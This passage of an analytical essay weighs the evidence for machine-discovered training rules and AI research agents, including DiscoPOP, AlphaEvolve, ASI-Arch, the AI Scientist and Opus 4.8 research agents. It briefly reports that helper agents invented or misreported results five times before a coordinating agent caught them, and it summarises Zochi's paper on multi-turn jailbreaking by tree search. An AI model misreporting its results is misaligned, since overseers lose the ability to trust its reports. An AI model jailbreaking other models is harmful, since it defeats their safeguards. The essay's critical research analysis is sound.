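| 11 times lower | −0.12 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 4.5 times higher | 0.075 | 0.656 | 0.878 |
| 150 times higher | 0.25 | 0.576 | 0.777 |

DPO's loss falls all the way down the table, as it should. DiscoPOP's rises at first, so at the start of training it pushes the model towards the answer that people rejected, and training could get stuck in a dip near x = −0.12. Lu and colleagues noticed the odd shape and suggested that it might help by adding randomness or a kind of curriculum. A person seems unlikely to have proposed this function on theoretical grounds, which is evidence that it is original but not that it is good.

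The measured benefit is small:

| Test | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.89 | 7.92 |
| Wins against GPT-4 | 11.2% | 13.2% |
| Wins against GPT-4, adjusted for length | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Wins against people's summaries | 88.3% | 87.6% |

The middle rows look best for DiscoPOP, but Hugging Face had published a DPO version of the same model that won 14.7% on the length-adjusted measure, which eliminates DiscoPOP's lead. The loss with the highest MT-Bench score in the search did worse than DPO against GPT-4, so the search had partly overfitted to MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP because it also did well on the later tests, so those tests are a less independent check.

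DiscoPOP's main weakness is its sensitivity to β. In an experiment with film reviews, training failed to converge when β was 0.01 or less, or 2.5 or more. At 0.01 the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews although the goal was positive ones, probably because of the dip. The search had used only a β of 0.05.

### Use in training language models

Researchers have used DiscoPOP, a machine-discovered rule, to train a language model. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another case, in which a program learned a preference loss on simulated robots and researchers then applied that loss to language models.

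*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to improve on GRPO. Agents running on Gemini 3 Pro proposed and coded 63 variants, and each was used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems. The best variant raised a weighted average over six tests from 47.8 to 52.5. About 70% of that gain comes from one test, the 2025 AIME, where the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, a difference of five problems out of 30. The search also used the weighted average to choose which variants to develop, so part of the gain may be luck. A fresh set of problems would be a fairer test.

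No AI company appears to have reported using a machine-discovered rule to train a leading model, though these companies publish few details of their training. In September 2026, Luo named PPO and GRPO as the kind of objective that language models use. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) traces a path from older policy gradients through PPO to GRPO and the methods derived from it. Even *EvoTrainer* (2026), a system that automates much of the training process, keeps a GRPO-style objective with DAPO's separate clipping limits.

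DiscoRL would be awkward to use for training language models. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, while an Atari agent chooses among at most 18 actions. GRPO doesn't use a value function, whereas the released DiscoRL code adds 600 numbers for the agent to predict. Discovering a new rule on language tasks would also take a lot of compute, because the outer loop needs many complete training runs.

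### Whether DiscoRL is foundational

DiscoRL has a better claim to being a foundational advance than Swish or Lion. A neural network can represent far more rules than a short formula can, and DiscoRL's network worked in games with different images and actions from those it was trained on. It also uses predictions that people hadn't specified. If the trend so far continues, learned rules could keep improving as they are trained in more environments, which hand-written rules don't do.

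One objection is that people designed the surrounding system and left the program to find only the missing part. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *AI Finds A Way*, arguing that AI discoveries still depend on careful problem formulation and strong checks. This matters for whether a machine could have done the research alone, but it doesn't settle who had the idea. Schulman's team also already had policy gradients, value functions and Atari when it devised PPO.

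Opacity seems to me a more serious problem for the claim than scaffolding.

Developers adopted SwiGLU and Adam without a sound theory of either, but both can be written in a line or two, so other people could examine and modify them. Disco103, by contrast, is a file of network weights. Oh and colleagues analysed what Disco57's predictions mean, but Luo still calls Disco103's update machinery an "uninspected black box".

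David Silver, who worked on both AlphaGo and DiscoRL, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that professional Go players studied AlphaGo Zero's new opening patterns and adopted them in normal play. They could do this because everyone can see the moves on a board, but nobody has yet extracted a comparable lesson from Disco103 that a researcher could write into a hand-made rule.

Adoption has been slight so far. The code had 370 stars and 26 forks on GitHub in early December 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DiscoRL*, which indicates early interest but not use. The follow-up work by Gaspard, Luo and Li mostly tests the rule or the procedure behind it. Gaspard built on the discovery procedure, which people invented. The machine-discovered rule itself has not become the basis for later methods.

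On the three criteria, DiscoRL does well on breadth, shows a large gain that has been tested only narrowly, and fails on later use. The judgment on later use is provisional because the paper is only about a year old, and PPO was five years old when InstructGPT made it central to language models.

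## Language-model agents that search for better architectures and training code

A language model can write its proposals as ordinary code, which is easier to read than a file of weights such as Disco103. GPT-4 did this on a small scale when it wrote DiscoPOP. Since 2025, researchers have let language models rewrite whole attention layers and the low-level code that runs on training chips.

When a language model proposes the candidates, the search can cover any program the model can write, so people no longer have to list the building blocks. The proposals also draw on the literature in the model's training data, so the search wastes fewer tests. One of the searches behind Lion trained 20,000 to 30,000 small models, while ASI-Arch, the best-known architecture search by agents, ran 1,773 experiments. But drawing on the literature also makes it harder to tell whether the model invented an idea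 or recalled it.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search from Google DeepMind in which Gemini models write the mutations. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats this loop:

1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with other good programs as inspiration.
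2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has added, such as equations or papers.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits, each consisting of a passage of code and its replacement.
4. The system runs the edited program, usually on easy tests first and on harder ones only if it does well.
5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, which keeps a varied population instead of just the leader.

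FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. It can also use around 100 hours of computation to test one candidate, enough to train a small network.

People still choose the problem and decide how to score solutions, and this can be a large part of the research. Google DeepMind says most of its mathematical experiments took a few hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the goals until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

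### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method the first improvement in 56 years. A footnote explains that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method can. Applying it five times over multiplies 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer. But this version doesn't reduce the computation in neural networks, because their weights are normally real and each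 complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by improving a program that uses gradient descent to search for such methods. People supplied a standard version that used the Adam optimiser. Across 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve replaced Adam with AdamW, started the search from smaller random values, added noise, and penalised numbers far from a whole or half number. Although replacing Adam with AdamW is textbook advice, the 48-step method can't have come from the training text if nobody had found it before. This is good evidence that a language model inside a search can produce new knowledge, at least when a program can check the answer exactly.

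### The saving in Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve's direct contribution to machine learning is faster code. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini. This made the kernel, the code that carries out that operation on the chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

These two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so speeding it up could never have saved more than that. The compute-equivalent gain is about 1.01, compared with at least six for the transformer on English-to-German translation. One percent of Gemini's training is still worth a lot of money, and the work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. But the new kernel computes the same results as the old one, so the method of learning hasn't changed.

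The same is true of AlphaEvolve's other engineering results. It sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a standard attention kernel, by up to 32.5%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google had used the rule for over a year when it announced AlphaEvolve. The evidence that these results are useful in practice is stronger than it is for most published architectures, though it comes only from inside Google.

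Mario Krenn, who leads a research group on artificial scientists, called the AlphaEvolve paper "quite spectacular" in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Google had not yet given outside researchers access to the system, so others built their own versions. One open-source version, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes further uses of AlphaEvolve, including in new proofs of how hard it is to approximate the best route in the travelling salesman problem.

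One of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems is now too easy to separate good systems from bad ones. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, and AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that four newer methods reached final scores within 0.000000001 of one another, and did so early in their runs.

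### ASI-Arch's search for attention layers

ASI-Arch, built by a group centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University, looked for new architectures instead of faster code. It worked on linear attention, and its baseline was DeltaNet, a human design from 2021 that researchers found a way to train in parallel in 2024. Plain linear attention adds each new value to whatever its memory S already holds under the same key. DeltaNet first subtracts what is there:

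$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t\,\big(v_t - S_{t-1}^{T} k_t\big)^{T}$$

Suppose the memory holds the value 3 under a key of length 1, and the same key arrives with the value 5. Plain linear attention then returns 8, while DeltaNet with β = 1 returns 5.

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a system of language-model agents about 150 notes summarising some 100 papers on linear attention. In each round, OpenAI's models received one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50 and the most relevant notes, then wrote a rationale and the code for a new layer. Other agents rejected duplicates, checked that the layer couldn't use later words, fixed errors and analysed the results. Each design's score was the average of its improvement in loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's rating of its elegance, efficiency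 and novelty.

The search had three stages and took about 20,000 GPU-hours, half of them in the first stage:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 passed |
| 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 succeeded |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | Best design 0.97 points above DeltaNet |

Xu and colleagues call the 105 designs state of the art based on the second stage, in which models were trained on only about three tokens per parameter instead of the usual 20. This stage therefore mainly measured how well a design learns early in training.

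### One search reported in two papers

The claim that attracted the most attention is that the best design improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2, a strong human design, improved on it by only 0.34. Reports have credited this comparison both to ASI-Arch and to a later system from an overlapping group, which *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes. Both papers give 1,773 rounds, 105 successful designs and identical scores for every model on every test. They evidently describe the same search, so the result should be counted only once.

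The ASI-Arch paper says the final models trained on 15 billion tokens, but the ASI-Evolve paper says 100 billion. This discrepancy matters because training on 100 billion tokens would make the final comparison a much more serious test. A less important discrepancy is that the ASI-Arch paper gives 1,350 as the number of designs that passed the first stage, while the ASI-Evolve paper gives it as the number of designs generated.

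### How much the 0.97 points mean

The averages below cover 14 tests at 1.3 billion parameters:

| Model | Average score | Difference from DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | −0.58 |
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | 0 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38 | +0.34 |
| Weakest of the five agent designs | 51.11 | +0.07 |
| Mean of the five agent designs | 51.60 | +0.56 |
| Best of the five agent designs | 52.01 | +0.97 |

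The headline compares the best of five designs with a single Mamba2 model. On average, the five beat Mamba2 by 0.56 points, and the weakest did worse than Mamba2. The five designs also beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search, but by 0.29 on six new ones.

Gated DeltaNet's score is a reason for caution about the baselines. The model adds a gate to DeltaNet that lets old memories fade, and the ASI-Arch team told the language-model judge to treat it as a 10 and DeltaNet as a 5. Yet it scored below DeltaNet. Most of the deficit comes from two tests, BoolQ and QA4MRE. The QA4MRE scores are consistent with a test of only 120 questions, in which case the five-point deficit there amounts to six answers. Without those two tests, Gated DeltaNet leads DeltaNet by 0.29 points.

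The paper's table gives one score per model with no error bars, so differences of half a point mean little. The evidence for the best agent design is stronger, because its lead over DeltaNet grows to 1.15 points without the same two tests.

A bigger problem for the claim is that the five designs trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99% more memory. In the time the slowest one took to train, DeltaNet could have trained on 48% more text, which might have closed the gap. Better low-level code might make the new designs faster, but not necessarily as fast as DeltaNet. The comparison therefore doesn't establish any compute-equivalent gain.

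*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026) uses a fairer rule, giving fewer training tokens to designs that use more compute. It describes a team of 16 agents running on GPT-6 Astra. The team gets 80 attempts to find a better layer at 150 million parameters, and the best one is then scaled up to 1.3 billion. The baseline is GDN2, a design published in 2026, with Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention as further comparisons. That choice of baseline suggests that none of ASI-Arch's 105 designs has become the standard starting point in its field.

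### Where ASI-Arch's ideas came from

Xu and colleagues asked a language model to trace each component of each design to the notes on published papers, to the system's own earlier experiments, or to neither:

| Source of the idea | All designs | The 105 successful designs |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original | 10.1% | 6.6% |

These labels are rough, since nobody can cleanly separate a model's original idea from one partly drawn from its training data, but the pattern is plausible. The successful designs relied more on what the system had learned from its own tests and less on ideas with no identifiable source. They also stuck to familiar components, mainly gates and convolutions. The best one, FusionGatedFIRNet, sends information along several short-range and long-range paths and gives each path its own gate instead of using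 a softmax, which would make the paths compete.

People prepared the notes for the original search. In a later trial with 120 results, GPT-5.5 prepared them instead, and the search did about as well, so this part of the human contribution seems replaceable.

The most interesting result came when the system condensed the 105 designs into general rules about gates and routing, then applied them to three other families of linear-time models with 340 million parameters. The gains were 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA is the most similar of the three to DeltaNet, and the other two gains are too small to mean much without repeated runs. Even if all three gains are real, adding better gates to existing layers is incremental refinement. ASI-Arch's search space was much wider than Zoph and Le's, so it could have proposed a different principle, but its instructions, notes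 and starting designs all steered it towards improving DeltaNet.

### ASI-Evolve on data and reinforcement learning

ASI-Evolve made its own contributions in two other tasks. In one, it wrote rules for cleaning academic web text, such as rules for removing duplicates and stray formatting code. Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, averaged 44.13 across 18 tests when they used the cleaned text and 40.17 when they used the original. Training on the best human-made dataset in the comparison gave an average of 42.42.

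Four multiple-choice tests account for 88% of the gain. The MMLU score rose from 27.5 to 46.1, where guessing gives 25. The score on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge without multiple-choice options, rose only from 25.3 to 26.7. The cleaned text may have improved the model's handling of multiple-choice questions more than its knowledge. Still, a gain of nearly four points at this scale is more substantial than the architecture result, and it fits the evidence that better text has driven much of the progress in pretraining.

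In the other task, ASI-Evolve spent 300 rounds looking for a better rule than GRPO, starting from notes on ten papers published since GRPO. It tested candidates on a 4-billion-parameter model and the best ones on a 14-billion-parameter model. The strongest rule raised the score on a set of competition problems from 67.5 to 80.0 and on the 2024 AIME from 20.0 to 31.7. The first set appears to have 40 problems, so that gain equals five more problems solved.

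Xu and colleagues highlight a rule that replaces GRPO's comparison with the group average. Each answer's advantage is its average difference in reward from every other answer, after a function called tanh has squashed the differences:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\tanh(r_i - r_j)$$

If one of four answers is correct, it gets tanh(1) = 0.76 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. GRPO gives +1.73 and −0.58, the same three-to-one ratio. Whenever rewards are 0 or 1, the new formula is a constant times the difference between the reward and the group average, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. So the "comparative" advantage, which looks like the rule's main idea, is mostly an old idea written in a new way. The rule also has adjustable clipping limits and randomly ignores some of the most influential tokens, and these change GRPO more.

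### One agent's long architecture project

ASI-Arch kept a pool of designs, while Safdar and Saadeldin studied a simpler arrangement in which one agent worked on one design for ten weeks and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent tried to improve an image classifier whose attention compares feature channels instead of positions in the picture. It tested about 100 changes, one at a time, and kept a change only if it beat the current best.

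Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first change, adding a feed-forward network after each attention step, produced 79.5% of the gain, and transformers have had this component since 2017. The final model also had more than three times as many parameters as the starting one. Most of the improvement therefore came from repairing a weak baseline, and Safdar and Saadeldin themselves compare the agent to a well-read research assistant.

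The agent became less productive as the problem got harder. On ImageNet, two of its 18 changes succeeded, and together they added 0.26 points. After the second success, which adapted a published method called Linformer, the agent tried five narrow variations of that change, and all failed. The agent repeatedly called for a "fundamentally different operator family" in its notes, but then proposed another variation.

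Safdar and Saadeldin blame the workflow for most of this caution. The loop discards every change without an immediate benefit, which makes the search a hill climb regardless of the agent's preferences. They attribute the rest to the agent, which avoided risks after a bold failure and kept returning to well-known papers. They judged this division from a single run and did not measure it. In partial support, the share of proposals that changed the code rather than just the settings rose from 5% to 76% when they gave the same agent access to papers and encouraged code changes. Because they changed several things at once, it isn't clear which one mattered.

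The workflow matters especially for foundational ideas, because an idea like self-attention may need time before it improves results. Zhang and colleagues built a system that partly avoids abandoning such ideas too early. A coordinating agent assigns experiments to parallel workers, and each worker keeps developing its own version even when that version trails the overall best. Every agent also starts each session without its old conversation, so that an earlier decision to give up doesn't carry over.

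With budgets of up to a billion tokens, this system beat three others on every task. On four software tasks, it was behind after a quarter of the budget but finished ahead. One run of a competing system stopped improving after 231 million tokens, and its agents ran no tools in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions. Zhang and colleagues tested the systems on software, kernel and algorithm tasks, mostly with one run per task, so it is uncertain whether the same design would help agents find new architectures.

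### A test on Meta's search users

Meta has deployed agent-written changes to a neural network in a live product. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to improve a model that ranks suggested searches and handles over a billion requests a day. In 31 days, the agents completed 1,097 experiments and kept 325 changes. They used about 360,000 GPU-hours, 18 times as many as ASI-Arch.

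Many of the 325 changes may have had no effect. The agents kept a change if it lowered the prediction error by at least 0.0005, the average difference between repeated runs of the same model. If such differences follow a bell curve, about a fifth of changes with no effect would pass by chance. Li and colleagues therefore treat the 325 as search decisions, not confirmed improvements. The total reduction in error of 0.0224, about 3.4%, is far too large to be this kind of noise.

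In a live test lasting over a week, people who got the new model searched 0.23% more (±0.15 percentage points). The new model also made the page appear more slowly, which the agents' score did not account for. The two most valuable changes adjusted how the training loss treats certain examples. The third most valuable was a learned gate on the output of attention, which was already in the literature but which the team had never tried.

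Engineers chose the score and redirected the agents when they got stuck, for example after eight failed attempts to tune the optimiser. They also suggested content-embedding transformers, one of which is among the architectural successes. As with AlphaEvolve's kernel, the company that ran the search also ran the test, and the changes suit one company's system. Still, the live test is stronger evidence of practical value than a benchmark average. It shows agents finding useful places for known methods in a model experts had already tuned.

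## Research projects that agents carried from idea to paper

In the searches by AlphaEvolve, ASI-Arch and Meta's agents, people set the goal and an automatic score showed whether a change had helped. Other systems choose a question within a broad topic, run the experiments and write a paper. No single score can show whether such a project succeeded. Its paper may pass peer review, make correct claims and change what other researchers do, but none of these guarantees the others. The paper that introduced the Adam optimizer, for example, passed review and changed the field even though its convergence proof was wrong.

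### The first AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the best-known system of this kind with several universities. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe the first version. It starts from a short program written by people, such as code that trains a small transformer on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes, and then goes through four stages:

1. A language model proposes ideas, each with an experimental plan and the model's own ratings for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system searches a database of papers and drops ideas that look too similar to existing work.
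2. A coding assistant edits the program and runs up to five rounds of experiments, with up to four further attempts when the code fails.
3. The assistant writes the paper section by section from its notes and plots, and looks for work to cite.
4. Another language model reviews the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS.

A paper cost less than 15 dollars. Lu and colleagues claimed that some papers exceeded the acceptance threshold of a top conference, but the judge was their own automated reviewer. A later account in Nature, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, makes it possible to see how lenient an updated version of that reviewer is. The comparison with people comes from a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers:

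| Reviewer | Accepts papers that the conference rejected | Rejects papers that the conference accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% |

Human reviewers and the automated reviewer are both right about 66% of the time when accepted and rejected papers count equally, which is the basis for calling the automated reviewer comparable to people. But people err mostly by rejecting papers that were accepted, while the automated reviewer errs mostly by accepting papers that were rejected. People were 2.8 times as likely to accept a paper that the other committee had accepted as one that it had rejected (48% against 17%). For the automated reviewer the ratio is only 1.6 (83% against 52%), so an acceptance from it is weaker evidence of quality. The Nature paper also reports that the system's papers improve with newer language models and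 more computation. The automated reviewer scored those papers too, so the improvement in scores doesn't establish that the papers became more correct.

An outside evaluation of the first version, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), was much less favourable. It found that five of 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and those that ran often produced logically flawed or misleading results. The novelty check relied on simple keyword searches and judged novelty poorly. Such a search easily misses an old idea under a new name. A search for "Swish", for example, would not have found the earlier proposals of the same function. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) lists three other systems, Robin, AI-Researcher and VirSci, that choose among their own candidate ideas without judging whether any of them is new.

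### What people selected for the workshop

The second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), no longer needs a program written by people. It first writes a proposal resembling a paper's abstract. It then builds a working prototype, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and finishes with ablations. At each stage it tries several versions of the code in parallel, repairs some of those that crash, and develops the most promising. A language model picks the best version as the starting point for the next stage.

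Yamada and colleagues tested the system on an ICLR 2025 workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative and unexpected results. The system generated about 20 ideas on the workshop's theme and about 20 more on practical uses of deep learning. The researchers chose three of these, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each. According to the Nature paper, they also checked whether the code implemented the idea and ran without errors. They did not edit the code, the results or the text.

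Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. They argue that the system would have written the same papers without their involvement, but at greater cost because it would also have had to finish many others. This is true, and it supports the claim that the system can write a passable paper. But telling which of one's own projects worked is an important research skill, and here people did that for the system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that evaluations should measure how much human scientific work is hidden in a result, and choosing the manuscripts is one example of such work.

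### Scores of 6, 7 and 6

The workshop received 43 submissions, including the three from the AI Scientist. The reviewers knew that some papers might come from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions, and the other two scored lower.

The organisers and the team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any successful AI paper, because the field had not decided whether to publish such work. The paper passed the reviewers, so it was withdrawn and no workshop published it. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the organisers therefore never carried out the final review, in which they could still have rejected it. According to the Nature paper by Lu and colleagues, the organisers later said that they would in all likelihood have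 accepted it.

The workshop's standard was also fairly low: it accepted 70% of submissions, while the main ICLR conference accepted 32%. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. Even with a 30% chance each, at least one would be accepted 66% of the time. One acceptance out of three therefore doesn't show that the system writes papers as good as the typical workshop submission, let alone a conference paper. Members of the team reviewed all three by the main conference's standards and concluded that none was good enough.

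### The paper that passed

The successful paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has learned to add and to multiply should be able to handle an expression that mixes the two. The system proposed training an LSTM with an extra loss term that penalises large changes between the vectors for consecutive symbols, and tested this on artificial arithmetic expressions. The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made training worse.

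The workshop reviewers liked the clear account of a failed idea but asked why the penalty should have helped. The objection is serious, because there is no obvious reason why "3" and "+" should have similar vectors just because they are neighbours. The original proposal also included translation and comparisons with rival methods, but the paper tested only short arithmetic expressions.

Yamada and colleagues found a worse problem when they inspected the code, which was that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. If 57% of the test expressions had also appeared in training, a penalty that raised accuracy on new expressions by ten points would have raised the measured accuracy by only about four. The overlap could therefore have hidden the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The paper's text also contradicted one of its figures, which showed a model with attention clearly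 outperforming the plain LSTM.

The paper's wording suggested that the penalty applied to the LSTM's hidden states, when it applied to the input vectors. The reviewer who gave the 7 described it the wrong way, so a favourable review rested partly on a misunderstanding of the method, although human authors also benefit from such mistakes. The paper met the workshop's standard, but its negative result is unreliable. Even a reliable result would have given other researchers little to build on, because it would have ruled out only one poorly motivated penalty for one kind of network.

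### Zochi's conference paper

In May 2025, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its AI system Zochi into the main proceedings. *Tempest* presents a program that uses tree search to get language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. Both tree search and attempts to get around safety rules were already familiar, so the paper looks more like a useful combination than a new principle.

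People contributed to Zochi's paper, though the extent is unclear. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say in one place that people helped only to prepare the manuscript, and in another that they also helped with internal review and the rebuttal, a reply to reviewers that can change their decision. Zochi's result is still stronger evidence than the AI Scientist's that a system can produce publishable work, because main conferences have higher standards than workshops.

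A single acceptance is weak evidence, however. Kirgis and colleagues point to the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI systems can also produce papers cheaply, so a developer could submit many and announce only the successes.

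### Two unpublished questions for Opus 4.8

Kirgis and colleagues avoided these problems by using reviewers who already knew the subject. They took the central question from each of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. They gave each question to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for model use, computing time for experiments, internet access and, after an extension, six days. An author of each original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agents' paper as if for the conference.

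The first question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The second question concerned TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions about tables from examples in its input, without retraining. Such models become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agents had to design an alarm that would go off only if accuracy had dropped, using the model's internal workings but no correct answers for the new data.

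The agents did all the research engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but they did not.

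The reviews were nevertheless clear rejections:

| | Personality traits | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

In the personality paper, the agents picked five traits, including "cheerful" and "formal", without a principled reason. They measured each trait mainly by how many of the model's words came from a list associated with it. This is partly circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not anything else about it has changed. In a fair comparison, changing the weights worked no better than an existing method that changes the model's internal activity as it runs. However, David Africa, who reviewed the paper, found one result significant. The agents had trained a model to adopt the style of a misaligned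 AI without making it give harmful answers more generally.

In the TabPFN paper, the agents tried several internal signals, such as attention patterns and gradients. When these failed, they concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, agreed from his own experience that the signals they tried don't work, but he called the conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy because other signals might still work. The agents also proposed an alarm based only on the model's outputs, which Nguyen considered close to a copy of earlier methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 with artificial changes to the data and only 0.60 with real ones.

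### Why the projects failed

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, so a shortage of initial ideas doesn't seem to have been the main problem. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the personality project, they planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the TabPFN project, they ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction again.

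The agents began with their most ambitious ideas, so their habit of discarding hypotheses left them with the weakest ones. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Small experiments pose the same danger for automated searches, but here the agents also chose the experiments. Uszkoreit's group, by contrast, kept working on self-attention when the early versions only roughly matched LSTMs.

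Throughout the projects, the agents could get criticism from another copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. This reviewer noticed many of the faults that the experts later raised, but listed the serious ones alongside minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. Both projects ended with more than half the model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have saved them.

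However, the agents did not appear to cheat. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the coordinating agent caught all five cases in which a helper had invented or misreported results. Honest reporting made individual findings more trustworthy, but it couldn't make up for badly chosen experiments.

To check whether Opus 4.8 or its software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol used a real dataset in which the data had changed naturally, which was a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for larger experiments or writing. The paper again had no novel contribution.

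Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose a possible bias, since several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. No human researchers attempted the same questions under the six-day limit, and NeurIPS often rejects papers by people too. Still, the faults in the two papers are specific and don't depend on the reviewers' taste. The study is good evidence that these agents could not turn a reasonable starting idea into a sound research project, but much weaker evidence about newer models or other kinds of question.

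### Research with a fixed score

Agents do better when somebody has already decided what counts as success. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which several agents worked in parallel on a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem is how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, which stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. An automatic test scored the trained model. Kirgis and colleagues note that the agents did better than people in a limited comparison.

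That problem is more open than speeding up a piece of code, because the agents could choose among many methods. But since their work was scored, they didn't have to decide when the evidence was good enough, which was the decision the Opus 4.8 agents handled worst. A high score also can't show whether the winning method was new or a combination of known techniques. Finding out would require tracing where its parts came from, as Xu and colleagues tried to do for ASI-Arch.

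### What the agent swarms produced

The agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran had even less guidance than the Opus 4.8 agents, because they received a scope but no research question. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and the agents verified their claims by proof or computation where possible. They wrote notes, drafts and formal proofs on optimisation, thermodynamics, transport, catalysis and how particles clump together. In a sixth area they proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody has carried out.

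Gusev and Bernal Neira write that much of this output appears incremental, like most of a working scientist's output. They don't intend this as a criticism. Their classification is provisional because they estimate that a full review would take them months. Some results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed to make a novel contribution on the TabPFN question.

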